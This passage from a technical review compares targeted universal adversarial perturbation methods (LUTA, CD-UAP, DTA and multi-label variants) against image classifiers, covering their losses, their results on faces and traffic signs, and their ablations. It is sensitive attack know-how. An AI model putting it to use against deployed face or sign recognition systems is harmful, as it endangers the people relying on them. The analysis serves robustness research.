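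They also filtered the non-source training images, keeping only those that the network labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 60%. This gave useful gradients from fewer images. They did not filter the source images. On one graphics card, 100 iterations with a batch size of 128 took between 19 and 34 minutes, depending on the network.

The second stage runs for at least 100 iterations and continues until the fooling ratio on source images reaches γ, set at 80%. This rule does not test even the weak formal condition that leakage stay below γ, so the search can stop at any level of leakage. Only the non-source half of the gradient limits leakage.

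A pattern from the first stage may already fool more than 80% of source images, because the first stage is unconstrained. Without the minimum of 100 iterations, the second stage would then stop immediately and return a pattern computed without taking the other classes into account. The minimum ensures that the search draws at least 6,400 non-source images, or about six for each of the 999 non-source ImageNet classes.

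### CD-UAP and the case for balanced batches

The loss in CD-UAP only has to move source images away from their current label, because the attack does not aim at a particular wrong one. Zhang and colleagues developed CD-UAP partly in response to the original algorithm for universal perturbations. That algorithm takes one training image at a time, finds the smallest extra change that makes the network mislabel it, adds this change to the pattern, and repeats this until the network mislabels enough images. The algorithm treats every class alike, and it is slow because it does not use a graphics processor to handle many images at once.

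CD-UAP uses batches and a weighted loss:

*L = α L_source + β L_other*

Half of each batch comes from the source classes and half from the rest. Zhang and colleagues call this the "half-half" strategy, and LUTA and DTA use it too. A typical CD-UAP experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has five source classes. A batch of 128 images drawn at random would contain about six source images and 122 others, and the loss on the others would dominate. With one source class out of 1,000, about seven in eight random batches of 128 would contain no source image, so most steps would not advance the attack.

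An attacker could instead draw images at random and multiply the source loss by 19, the ratio of non-source to source classes on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked almost as well as balanced batches. A likely reason for the difference is that six source images give a noisier estimate of the average gradient than 64 do, and multiplying the estimate by 19 multiplies its noise too. Balanced batches also make the weights easier to choose, and Zhang and colleagues set both to 1.

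### Three possible losses for source images

Let *c* be the label that the network gives an image before the attack, *z_i* the logit of class *i* once the pattern is added, and *P_c* the probability of *c* with the pattern. Zhang and colleagues considered three losses for source images:

- the negative of the cross-entropy loss for *c*, which equals ln *P_c*;
- the logit itself, *z_c*;
- a bounded logit loss, max(*z_c* − max_(*i≠c*) *z_i*, 0), which is the lead of *c* over the next-highest class, or zero if *c* has no lead.

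Minimising any of these losses makes the network less likely to keep the label *c*, but they differ in how strongly they push an image on which the pattern already fools the network. The invented example below has only two classes. The last three columns show how fast each loss changes with the source logit, which determines the strength of the push.

| Logits (source, rival) | State of the image | Push from cross-entropy | Push from logit | Push from bounded logit |
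|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 5) | not yet fooled | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 6) | just fooled | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | fooled by a wide margin | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The negative cross-entropy loss pushes at nearly full strength on images far past the decision boundary, where this is least useful, but barely affects images that keep their label. The logit loss pushes every image equally, including those already fooled. Under either loss, a pattern can keep lowering the total by driving fooled images further past the boundary, at the expense of the other classes. Under the bounded loss, an image stops influencing the pattern once another class scores higher than its original label. It influences the pattern again only if a later change makes the original label score highest.

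Zhang and colleagues justify the choice similarly, arguing that the two parts of the loss conflict, so each should have only a moderate effect on the gradient. They object to cross-entropy because it involves the logits of all classes, and to the plain logit because it has no lower bound. They also speculate that a perturbation can lower a well-trained network's top logit more easily than raise it, which would give the source loss an advantage over the loss that protects the other images. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, replacing the cross-entropy loss on source images with the bounded loss reduced the accuracy drop on the other classes from about 48 percentage points to 10.

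### Cross-entropy for the other images

For non-source images, the attacker wants to preserve the label *c*, so the simplest approach is to reverse the sign of the loss. Reversing the first option gives the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −ln *P_c*. The strengths in the table stay the same, but the push now raises the logit of *c*. This helps the attacker because an image that the network still labels confidently has almost no effect on the perturbation, while one whose *P_c* has fallen sharply has a strong effect that helps restore its label.

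For the bounded loss, the sign has to change inside the brackets, giving max(max_(*i≠c*) *z_i* − *z_c*, 0). Changing it outside would reward larger leads for images that are already correctly labelled and do nothing for those that are mislabelled. With the sign changed inside, the loss acts only after an image has been mislabelled, whereas cross-entropy also penalizes a small lead before that happens. This may be why cross-entropy worked slightly better than the bounded loss for non-source images on both CIFAR collections, with a somewhat larger accuracy drop for the source classes and a smaller one for the rest.

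The final version of CD-UAP uses the bounded logit loss for source images and cross-entropy for the rest. It trains only on images that the network labels correctly before the attack, so the predicted label *c* is also the true label. It updates the perturbation with Adam because Zhang and colleagues found that Adam converged faster than ordinary gradient descent. The search runs for a fixed number of iterations.

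### DTA and the target label

DTA keeps this structure and adds a term that favours the target label *t*. Its full loss is

*L = L_1 + L_2 + α L_other*

with

*L_1 = max(z_c − max_(i≠c) z_i, 0)*

*L_2 = max(max_(i≠t) z_i − z_t, −D)*

*L_other = −ln P_c*

Benz and colleagues compute the first two terms on source images and the third on non-source images. *L_1* is the same as CD-UAP's bounded loss and lowers the original class's logit until another class has a higher one. *L_2* is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It stops falling when the target's logit is higher by *D*, which they call the dominance value.

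Suppose the source class is "ostrich", the target is "zebra", the only other class is "bus", and *D* is 4. With the pattern, an ostrich image has logits of 6 for ostrich, 5 for zebra and 3 for bus. Ostrich leads the next class by 1, so *L_1* is 1. The strongest class other than zebra is ostrich, which leads zebra by 1, so *L_2* is also 1.

A bus image with the same pattern has logits of 1 for ostrich, 3 for zebra and 4 for bus. The probability of "bus" is *e*⁴ / (*e*¹ + *e*³ + *e*⁴) = 54.6 / 77.4 = 0.705, and its negative logarithm is 0.35. With α = 1, the loss for this batch of two images is 1 + 1 + 0.35 = 2.35.

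Other logits for the ostrich image show when each term is active:

| Logits (ostrich, zebra, bus) | Label | *L_1* | *L_2* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 5) | ostrich | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| (6, 5, 3) | ostrich | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (5, 3, 6) | bus | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 7, 3) | zebra | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| (3, 9, 4) | zebra | 0 | −4 | −4 |

In the third row, the network classifies the ostrich as a bus. CD-UAP would stop there because the image is already misclassified, but *L_2* still raises the zebra logit and lowers the bus logit. In the fourth row, the network already classifies the image as a zebra, and *L_2* still acts to widen the zebra logit's lead. In the last row, the zebra logit leads by 5, which is more than *D*, so neither term has a gradient.

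In the first row, the second-highest class is "bus", so *L_1* lowers the ostrich logit but has the side effect of raising the bus logit, which does not help to reach "zebra". *L_1* is also not strictly necessary. Whenever *L_2* is negative, zebra has the highest logit and *L_1* is zero, so reducing *L_2* is enough to produce the target label. *L_1* adds pressure to lower the ostrich logit while "ostrich" remains the label. Benz and colleagues found that removing either term made the attack worse by their criteria.

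### The reasons for clamping

The limits at 0 and −*D* are clamps, which stop a loss from falling below a set value. Benz and colleagues give two reasons for them. First, without clamps, the source loss can outweigh the loss on the other images, because it can always fall further as the network becomes more confident that ostriches are zebras. Second, clamps stop a few source images from dominating the gradient. Since one pattern has to work for the whole class, an image that already has the target label by a wide margin should not keep influencing the pattern while other source images still lack that label.

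Carlini and Wagner used a similar clamp in attacks on single images to keep the perturbation as small as possible. In a class-wise attack, the perturbation can use its whole budget, and the clamp instead limits how much of that budget goes to source images that no longer need it.

Benz and colleagues also tried a cross-entropy version of the source loss, with one part lowering the probability of the original label and another raising that of the target. It performed worse than the clamped version. They attribute this to the missing clamps and to cross-entropy changing all logits at once. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of universal patterns as features, had also found that cross-entropy led to lower fooling ratios, and they replaced it with a loss that only raises the target logit.

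The attacker can adjust two settings in DTA, α and *D*. Raising α protects the other classes more but lowers the fooling ratio. Raising *D* requires a wider lead for the target, which increases both fooling and leakage. Benz and colleagues set α to 1 in their main experiments, which worked well because each batch contained equal numbers of source and non-source images. They ran the search for 500 iterations. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used the Adam optimizer and only those training images that were classified correctly.

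### The methods compared

| | LUTA | CD-UAP | DTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | source class receives a chosen label | source classes receive any wrong label | source class receives a chosen label |
| Loss on source images | cross-entropy for the target label | bounded logit loss | bounded logit loss plus a target term clamped at −*D* |
| Loss on other images | cross-entropy for the correct label | cross-entropy for the original label | cross-entropy for the original label |
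| Balancing device | equal halves; gradients scaled to equal average length | equal halves; clamp at zero; weights α and β | equal halves; clamps at zero and −*D*; weight α |
| Stopping rule | 80% fooling ratio, after at least 100 second-stage iterations | fixed number of iterations | fixed number of iterations (500) |

Some of these differences matter little. Whether a method adds or subtracts its pattern makes no difference, and the correct and original labels are the same for images that the network classifies correctly. LUTA has no weight like α, but an attacker could add one by multiplying ρ by a constant.

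The way each method enforces the budget may matter more. For the maximum norm, LUTA cuts only the entries that exceed the budget, while the formula in the DTA algorithm rescales the whole pattern so that its largest entry equals the budget. If two entries are 30 and 5 and the budget is 15, cutting gives 15 and 5, while rescaling gives 15 and 2.5. Rescaling therefore lets a single extreme value weaken the rest of the pattern. However, Benz and colleagues' text describes this step only as a projection, so their code may not follow the formula.

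CD-UAP differs substantially from the other two methods because its goal is untargeted. LUTA and DTA have the same goal and differ mainly in how they treat source images that the pattern already fools. In DTA, a source image stops contributing once the target leads by *D*. If every source image in a batch has reached that point, the step serves only to protect the other images. In LUTA, the gradients of well-fooled source images also shrink, but ρ shrinks with them, and rescaling restores the step to its full size. The source images therefore keep roughly the same share of influence however well the attack is doing.

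The stopping rules affect how to interpret the published results. DTA runs for 500 iterations, so its fooling ratio shows what the search achieved in that time. LUTA can stop once its fooling ratio reaches 80%, so the reported ratio partly reflects the threshold that Akhtar and colleagues chose. A longer LUTA search might have fooled more source images, reduced leakage, or both.

All three methods treat the non-source images in nearly the same way, and none of them penalises the target label specifically. The cross-entropy loss is the same whether a jellyfish image loses probability to "zebra" or loses the same amount to "bus". But the leakage figures for LUTA and DTA count only the jellyfish images classified as "zebra", so these two methods minimise a broader kind of error than the figures measure.

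## How well the attacks work on standard image sets

Researchers tested LUTA, DTA and CD-UAP on convolutional networks published between 2014 and 2018, with images that were not used to compute the patterns. Every test below was a white-box attack.

### LUTA on ImageNet

Akhtar and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and MobileNet-V2. They drew ten source classes and ten target classes at random, which gave pairs such as airship to school bus, lion to orangutan and jellyfish to killer whale. For each pair and network, they computed one pattern within the maximum-norm budget of 15 and another within the Euclidean budget of 4,500. They computed the patterns from ImageNet's training images and scored them on its validation images.

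Akhtar and colleagues compared LUTA with the Universal Adversarial Network (UAN), a 2018 method by Hayes and Danezis that trains a second network to generate universal patterns. The original UAN, which lets the pattern grow after each iteration until it reaches a size limit, fooled only 10 to 15% of source images on these pairs. They replaced this growth with LUTA's step, which brings the pattern back within a fixed budget after each iteration. UAN has no way to protect non-source classes, so they stopped its training when its leakage matched LUTA's for the same pair.

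The averages over the ten pairs, in per cent, were:

| Network | Budget | LUTA fooling ratio | Leakage | Enhanced UAN fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | maximum norm | 80.6 | 29.9 | 62.6 |
| ResNet-50 | maximum norm | 79.6 | 31.1 | 58.2 |
| Inception-V3 | maximum norm | 71.0 | 24.1 | 58.6 |
| MobileNet-V2 | maximum norm | 86.4 | 37.1 | 64.6 |
| VGG-16 | Euclidean | 87.4 | 30.4 | 69.8 |
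| ResNet-50 | Euclidean | 89.8 | 38.0 | 70.4 |
| Inception-V3 | Euclidean | 70.8 | 45.6 | 56.2 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Euclidean | 90.2 | 56.0 | 73.4 |

One fixed pattern can give most images of a class a label the attacker chose in advance, even when the two classes have nothing obvious in common. But the leakage is high. A 30% leakage rate for the attack on airships means that the network also gives the target label to 30% of images from other classes, such as jellyfish, buses and teapots. When the pattern's size was limited by Euclidean norm, MobileNet-V2 gave the target label to more than half of all non-source images.

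Changing the budget's norm on Inception-V3 left the fooling ratio at about 71% but raised leakage from 24.1% to 45.6%. The search ends only when the fooling ratio reaches 80%, so an average of 71% on new images suggests that these patterns worked better on the training images.

The scores for single pairs ranged from 60% to 98%, but much of this spread may be due to chance. With 50 test images per score, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.7 points between pairs. The observed standard deviation with the maximum-norm budget was 5.8 points on VGG-16 and 5.4 on ResNet-50. On Inception-V3 it was 9.9, more than sampling would explain. Each average covers 500 images, so the differences of 10 points or more between networks are much less likely to be due to chance.

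LUTA beat the enhanced UAN by 12 to 22 points. The comparison is informative because it held leakage equal, and an attacker can usually raise the fooling ratio by accepting more leakage. But it covers only the leakage level that LUTA happened to produce, and early stopping may have ended UAN's training before it produced a good pattern. UAN also has no loss on non-source images, so the result supports including such a loss but does not show how LUTA compares with other methods that have one.

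### Faces

Akhtar and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 that identifies people in VGG-Face2, a large collection of face photographs. They chose five pairs of people at random. For each pair, they computed a pattern to make the network mistake the first person for the second, and set aside 50 random images of the first person for testing.

The average fooling ratio was 81.6% with the maximum-norm budget and 78.8% with the Euclidean budget, about the same as on ImageNet. Leakage was only 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. The photographs of each person vary in expression, lighting and setting, so the attack did not depend on one pose.

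Akhtar and colleagues (2019) conjecture that faces leak less because they had cropped the images to the faces, which left little background to influence the pattern. An ImageNet photograph of an airship, by contrast, also contains sky, fields and buildings, which appear in photographs of many other classes. They did not test this conjecture, for example by repeating the attack on uncropped faces.

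### DTA on five collections

Benz and colleagues tested DTA on five image collections. For each one, they chose ten source and target pairs at random and attacked at least two networks, with a maximum-norm budget of 15. The rounded averages were:

| Collection | Images | Classes | Fooling ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 10 | about 80% | about 22% |
| EuroSAT | satellite images of land | 10 | over 94% | about 30% |
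| YCB | household objects, for research on robots | 98 | over 94% | about 30% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 1,000 | about 75% | about 16% |

The fifth collection, GTSRB, contains 43 kinds of German traffic sign and had the lowest leakage. In the best case, the pattern made both networks classify every "end of previous limitation" sign in the test set as "end of no passing". It pushed only 1.1% of the other signs into the target class on VGG-16 and 1.6% on ResNet-20. Both signs mark the end of a restriction, which may have made this pair easier than most. Other pairs were less alike, such as "wild animals possible" and "bicycle lane".

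Benz and colleagues suspect that signs are easy to attack selectively because images of the same sign differ so little. The conjecture about faces also concerns how much irrelevant variation the images contain. Low variation is probably not the full explanation, because about 30% of non-source images leaked on YCB. Its classes are individual objects, such as one type of cup, so images within a class presumably vary little too. The number of classes does not explain the pattern either, because YCB has more than twice as many as GTSRB.

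The leakage figures for CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, which have ten classes each, may be up to 11 points too high if they include correctly labelled images of the target class.

### LUTA and DTA side by side

Both groups tested their attacks on the same four ImageNet model designs, with a maximum-norm budget of 15. On average, LUTA fooled the models on 79.4% of source images with 30.6% leakage, while DTA fooled them on about 75% with about 16% leakage. DTA's lower leakage does not establish that it is the more selective method, because the tests differed in several ways.

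The two groups used different class pairs, and some pairs are harder than others. Benz and colleagues' pairs included wig to lab coat, photocopier to castle, and candle to howler monkey. The networks probably differed as well. Akhtar and colleagues used the trained weights that come with Keras, while Benz and colleagues worked in PyTorch, so their ResNet-50 networks may have had different weights.

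LUTA's 80% threshold and DTA's fixed 500 iterations also produced different trade-offs between fooling and leakage. The attacks may therefore be similarly capable and score differently because of their settings, or DTA may be better. To find out, researchers would have to run both methods on the same networks and pairs and compare fooling ratios at equal leakage, as Akhtar and colleagues did with UAN.

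### CD-UAP on groups of classes

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the untargeted CD-UAP by the drop in accuracy instead of leakage, and usually attacked several source classes at once. They used a maximum-norm budget of 10 on the two CIFAR datasets and 15 on ImageNet.

The CIFAR-10 tests covered attacks on six groups of three to seven source classes, using VGG-16 and ResNet-20. Accuracy fell by 69 to 82 percentage points on the source classes and by 3 to 22 points on the rest. The gap between the two drops ranged from 47 to 77 points.

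CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five, such as fish, trees and household furniture. Zhang and colleagues attacked each superclass on VGG-19 and ResNet-56. The drop in accuracy varied more on the source classes (31 to 71 points) than on the other classes (12 to 24 points). Large natural outdoor scenes were the easiest to attack selectively. On VGG-19, accuracy fell by 70.8 points on these scenes and 13.1 points on the other classes. Flowers were the hardest, with accuracy on ResNet-56 falling by 30.8 points on flowers and 24.2 points on the other classes.

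The ImageNet experiments used five groups of three classes and attacks on four networks. The table gives the drops in percentage points for source classes and other classes, with the gap in brackets.

| Source classes | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 46.0 / 19.5 (26.5) | 42.0 / 18.0 (24.0) | 52.0 / 18.5 (33.5) | 48.0 / 17.2 (30.8) |
| Sharks | 53.3 / 16.8 (36.5) | 55.3 / 16.1 (39.2) | 66.7 / 16.1 (50.6) | 61.3 / 12.9 (48.4) |
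| Aircraft | 69.3 / 17.7 (51.6) | 72.0 / 17.2 (54.8) | 65.3 / 16.8 (48.5) | 78.7 / 16.1 (62.6) |
| Racket, radiator, radio | 42.7 / 18.5 (24.2) | 37.3 / 17.3 (20.0) | 46.7 / 17.1 (29.6) | 44.0 / 14.4 (29.6) |
| Space objects | 20.0 / 18.5 (1.5) | 26.6 / 20.0 (6.6) | 43.3 / 20.4 (22.9) | 36.7 / 16.7 (20.0) |

On VGG-16, the attack on space objects was barely selective. Accuracy fell only 1.5 points more on space objects than on other images, a gap of about two of the group's 150 test images, which chance could easily produce. The gap is small partly because accuracy on space objects started at only 56.7%, which limits how far it can fall. Relative to its starting level, accuracy fell by 35% on space objects and 26% on other images, which is a wider difference but still indicates a weak attack.

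An attack can be selective even when the classes in its group have little in common. On all four networks, the attack on rackets, radiators and radios was more selective than the attack on space objects.

### Intended errors and leaks

Whether an attack stays hidden depends on how many errors of each kind a user would see. The papers report only rates, so the counts here are calculated from those rates.

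ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. At a fooling ratio of 80%, a LUTA pattern makes the network give the target label to 40 images of the source class. The 998 classes other than the source and target have 49,900 images, and at 30% leakage the network gives the target label to 14,970 of them, or about 374 for each intended error. At DTA's average leakage of 16%, it mislabels 7,984 of them this way, or about 213 for each intended error at 75% fooling.

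Anyone who counted the labels would easily notice such an attack. An unattacked network with perfect accuracy would label 0.1% of these images "school bus". Under attack, the share would be about 30% with LUTA's leakage and 16% with DTA's. Leakage would have to be at most about 0.08% for leaks not to outnumber the 40 intended errors.

CD-UAP has no single target label, so counting the classifier's output labels might not reveal it. The errors it causes could still attract attention. In its most selective ImageNet result, which targeted aircraft images on ResNet-152, the error rate on all other classes rose from 21.7% to 37.8%.

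A defender of these attacks could reply that few systems in use meet a thousand classes in equal numbers. A camera at an office door sees a few dozen people, and a sign reader sees a few dozen signs. If *N* classes are equally common, leaks outnumber intended errors once (*N* − 2) times the leakage exceeds the fooling ratio. The published scores give these thresholds:

| Attack | Fooling ratio | Leakage | Leaks outnumber intended errors from |
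|---|---|---|---|
| LUTA, ImageNet, maximum norm | 79.4% | 30.6% | 5 classes |
| DTA, CIFAR-10 | about 80% | about 22% | 6 classes |
| DTA, ImageNet | about 75% | about 16% | 7 classes |
| LUTA, faces, maximum norm | 81.6% | 1.9% | 45 people |
| DTA, best traffic-sign pair on VGG-16 | 100% | 1.1% | 93 signs |

For traffic signs and small groups of people, a pattern would cause more errors on the class it targets than leaks, which are errors on other classes. With 100 images of each of the 43 German signs, the best pattern would cause 100 intended errors and about 45 leaks. If 20 people passed an office camera equally often, a pattern aimed at one of them would cause about 82 intended errors and 34 leaks for every 100 photographs of each person. But with 1,000 people, it would cause about 23 leaks for each intended error.

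On ordinary photographs, the reply is much weaker, because leaks outnumber intended errors with as few as six or seven equally common classes. The balance improves as the source class becomes more common relative to the others. The thresholds also assume that every class leaks at the average rate. An attacker could do better than the average if most leaks come from classes that rarely appear in use, but average scores don't show whether they do.

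### Universal attacks without a source class

Attacks that do not have to spare any class succeed more often. When Zhang and colleagues treated every ImageNet class as a source class, their algorithm, CD-UAP, changed the network's label on 85.9 to 94.2% of images across four networks, with a budget of only 10. The original algorithm for universal perturbations had reached 77.8 to 84.0% on three of them. On VGG-16, CD-UAP changed the label on 93.7% of images, while the selective attack on frogs removed about two thirds of the network's correct labels on frogs, despite a budget of 15. The first measure counts every changed label and the second counts only lost correct labels, but the difference is large enough to suggest that protecting other classes makes an attack less effective.

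In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran a broader comparison of attacks on all classes, testing different loss functions for universal perturbations. They describe CD-UAP and DTA but do not measure selectivity. They computed the perturbations from 20,000 images for VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, with a budget of 10, and tested them on ImageNet's validation images.

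For a single fixed pattern, the best of six losses makes the logits of the altered image point in a different direction from those of the original. It changed 96.1% of labels on average, compared with 94.2% for negative cross-entropy and 88.3% for a margin loss similar to the bounded logit loss of CD-UAP. On VGG-19, however, Zhang and colleagues had found that their bounded loss fooled more images than cross-entropy did (94.2% against 93.5%). The better loss may therefore depend on training details, and neither result shows which loss best protects non-source classes.

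Weng and colleagues also report rates of up to 99.6% for trained generators, but these generators produce a different perturbation for each image, so the rates do not apply to a single pattern. Their results only partly support the claim that an attacker can do without the original training images. Replacing ImageNet images with MS-COCO photographs changed most averages for fixed patterns by less than three points, but the average for the margin loss fell from 88.3% to 77.5%.

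### Images with several labels

Some networks can assign several labels to one image, such as "person", "vehicle" and "road" for a street photograph. They score each label separately and assign every label whose score is above zero, so an attacker can remove "person" without having to replace it with another label. In 2025, Mahmood and Elhamifar developed universal patterns that change chosen labels and are meant to preserve the rest (*Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*).

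With 25 possible labels, there are 53,130 ways to choose five to attack, so computing a pattern for each combination would take too long. Mahmood and Elhamifar instead compute one pattern per label and add together the patterns for the labels under attack. They keep the patterns at right angles to one another. During the search, they add a random mixture of the other labels' patterns to each pattern and adjust that pattern so that its own label still changes.

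To protect the other labels, they use a penalty based on the score *F* before and after the attack:

*R = max(0, −tanh(F(x) · F(x + u)))*

where *u* is the combined pattern. If the score for "road" falls from 2 to 0.5, the network still reports a road, the product is positive and the penalty is zero. If it falls from 2 to −1, the label disappears and the penalty is tanh(2), or 0.96. Unlike the cross-entropy loss that LUTA, CD-UAP and DTA use on non-source images, this penalty ignores a label that is close to changing but has not yet changed.

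The tests used three photograph collections and a maximum-norm budget equivalent to about 13 out of 255. The largest test used 100 labels from OpenImages. The table gives the results in per cent. An attack succeeded if all the attacked labels changed.

| Labels attacked at once | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, separate pattern for each combination | 97.6 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
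| Success, sum of independently computed patterns | 97.6 | 29.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Success, Mahmood and Elhamifar's better version | 97.3 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| Other labels changed, same version | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.67 |

Patterns that work well alone interfere with one another when an attacker adds them together. Computing them to work in combination almost eliminates this interference.

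The method protects other labels only partly. On NUS-WIDE and MS-COCO, it changed between 3.0% and 10.5% of the labels not under attack. These percentages look small because each image has many possible labels, most of them absent. In an attack on one of the 40 MS-COCO labels, a rate of 8.9% means about 3.5 of the other 39 labels changed per image. The corresponding figures are 1.9 labels on NUS-WIDE and 0.7 on OpenImages.

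A stronger penalty preserves more of the other labels but makes the attack fail more often. On NUS-WIDE, when the penalty's weight rose from 15 to 30, the share of other labels that changed fell from 8.3% to 6.6%, and the attack's success rate fell from 98.5% to 85.5%. Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute this conflict to labels that often occur together, since a pattern that removes one also tends to affect the other.

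Their rate for other labels covers only images that contained the attacked labels and on which the attack succeeded, so it is not comparable with LUTA's leakage, which measures the effect on images outside the source class. If an attacker added a pattern against "person" to every frame from a street camera, the published rate would not describe the effect on frames without people.

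## What controls the balance between success and spill-over

LUTA, CD-UAP and DTA include ablations, which change or remove one part of a method at a time, to find out what makes a pattern fool more source images and what makes it spill over. Some changes make the pattern fool more source images but also spill over more, while others make the attack more selective by improving one score without worsening the other. Telling these two kinds of change apart requires scores at several settings.

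### Training without the other classes

All three teams tried computing the pattern without non-source images. Benz and colleagues removed the non-source part of DTA's loss and tested four class pairs on ResNet-50 for ImageNet and four on ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. The attack then fooled the networks on nearly 100% of source images, but average leakage rose to 74.5% on ImageNet and 98.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 16% and 22% in the main tests. On CIFAR-10 the result is a universal attack, since the network gives the target label to almost every image. Protecting the other classes lowers the success rate, as the full method works on only about 75 to 80% of source images.

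Zhang and colleagues tested five source classes from CIFAR-100. The table shows how the choice of training images and loss weights changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training images | Weight on source loss | Weight on other loss | Drop, source classes | Drop, other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half source, half other | 1 | 1 | 48.8 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Source only | 1 | 0 | 63.2 | 53.7 | 9.5 |
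| Random draw | 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Random draw | 19 | 1 | 48.2 | 19.4 | 28.8 |
| Random draw | 1 | 1/19 | 47.0 | 19.6 | 27.4 |

The pattern computed from source images alone reduced the network's accuracy to 2% on the source classes and 17% on the others. The last two rows use the same ratio of weights, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels the overall scale of a loss, so they should give nearly the same result. They differ by 1.2 points on the source classes and 0.1 on the rest, which roughly indicates how much results vary by chance. Balanced batches therefore have no clear advantage on the source classes, but they seem to preserve about two points of accuracy on the other classes.

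In the supplement to the 2019 LUTA paper, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the non-source images with source images and used the target label for all of them. They report that leakage rose by between 18.5% and 63.6%, but do not say whether these are relative increases or percentage points. Applied to the leakage at the maximum-norm budget, the two readings give very different results:

| Network | Leakage, full method (%) | Without non-source images, if the rise is relative | Without non-source images, if the rise is in points |
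|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 29.9 | 35.4 | 48.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.1 | 37.9 | 53.0 |
| Inception-V3 | 24.1 | 39.4 | 87.7 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 37.1 | 47.0 | 63.8 |

LUTA's use of non-source images prevents only 6 to 15 points of leakage if the increases are relative, but 19 to 64 if they are in points.

The fooling ratio changed by at most 5.2% in either direction. LUTA's stopping rule sets the same 80% target for both versions, so this result does not rule out a drawback to protecting other classes.

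### The weight on the other classes

Benz and colleagues tried five values of α, the weight DTA gives to the non-source loss. The table shows the fooling and leakage rates in per cent. It also shows the number of leaks per intended error, calculated from those rates by assuming that all classes are equally common.

| α | ImageNet fooling | ImageNet leakage | Leaks per intended error | CIFAR-10 fooling | CIFAR-10 leakage | Leaks per intended error |
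|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0 | 60.6 | 617 | 98.0 | 68.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 94.0 | 31.5 | 334 | 90.1 | 37.8 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 94.0 | 21.4 | 227 | 84.6 | 28.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 100 | 70.8 | 15.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.1 | none intended | 29.4 | 5.1 | 1.4 |

Each row shows a different trade-off between fooling and leakage. On ImageNet, raising α from 0.1 to 1 reduces leakage by 39 points and fooling by 4. Raising it to 2 reduces leakage by another 12 points and fooling by another 4. This setting is better than the default of 1 because it widens the gap between fooling and leakage from 73 to 81 points and more than halves the number of leaks per intended error. At α = 10, the attack stops working. The best value could lie anywhere between 1 and 10, since 2 is the only value tested in that range.

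This curve may not hold for other classes. Benz and colleagues do not name the class pair or pairs behind it, but every ImageNet fooling ratio is a multiple of 2%, as it would be for one source class with 50 test images. The 94% ratio at α = 1 is also far above the method's average of about 75%, so the curve probably covers one fairly easy pair. An attack on a harder pair might fail at α = 2.

On CIFAR-10, the gap is widest at the default setting (56.6 points) and almost as wide at α = 2 (55.5 points). The gap gives equal weight to a point of fooling and a point of leakage, but if classes are equally common, a point of leakage affects eight times as many images on CIFAR-10 and 998 times as many on ImageNet. An attacker who wants few leaks per intended error would choose α = 10 on CIFAR-10, even though that setting fools fewer than a third of the source images.

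Benz and colleagues probably excluded correctly labelled images of the target class from their CIFAR-10 leakage figures. The 5.1% leakage at α = 10 would probably be around 10% or more if it included them.

### Dominance and budget

The dominance value *D* is the lead that DTA is set to give the target's logit. In the ImageNet test, raising *D* increased fooling until fooling levelled off, while leakage kept rising almost linearly. Benz and colleagues do not recommend a value because the best one depends on the network and the images.

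The budget had a similar effect. The fooling rate rose sharply as the maximum-norm budget grew from 2.5 to 10 out of 255, then levelled off at around 90%, while leakage rose more steadily. A budget of 10 would therefore have fooled nearly as many images as the 15 used in the main experiments, with less leakage. This may not apply to harder class pairs, some of which stayed near a 60% fooling rate even at 15.

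Akhtar and colleagues also varied the budget, stopping each search after 200 iterations. For the attack from airship to school bus, a larger budget increased fooling on all four ImageNet networks, with either norm. Results for other class pairs were similar. The researchers plotted only the fooling ratio, so this test does not show how much leakage the larger budgets caused.

### The choice of loss

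Including non-source images does little to improve the balance if the loss on source images is too strong. In the CIFAR-100 test by Zhang and colleagues, using cross-entropy on both groups reduced accuracy by 60.4 points on the source classes and 50.5 on the others. This gap of about 10 points was hardly wider than with source images alone. The gap was 16 points with the plain logit loss on source images, and 31.5 with the bounded logit loss, which has no further effect once the classifier stops giving an image its original label.

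An unbounded loss on the non-source images causes the opposite problem, protecting those images so strongly that it suppresses much of the attack. When Zhang and colleagues used the plain logit for those images and kept the bounded loss for source images, accuracy fell by only 23.4 points on the source classes and 7.2 on the rest. Both results support their argument that neither part of the loss should dominate the gradient.

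Benz and colleagues compared versions of the DTA loss over four class pairs. Two of the alternatives to the full loss scored as follows, in per cent:

| Loss on source images | CIFAR-10 fooling | CIFAR-10 leakage | ImageNet fooling | ImageNet leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.9 | 49.3 | 83.5 | 24.0 |
| Target term *L_2* only | 87.6 | 35.3 | 85.0 | 27.0 |

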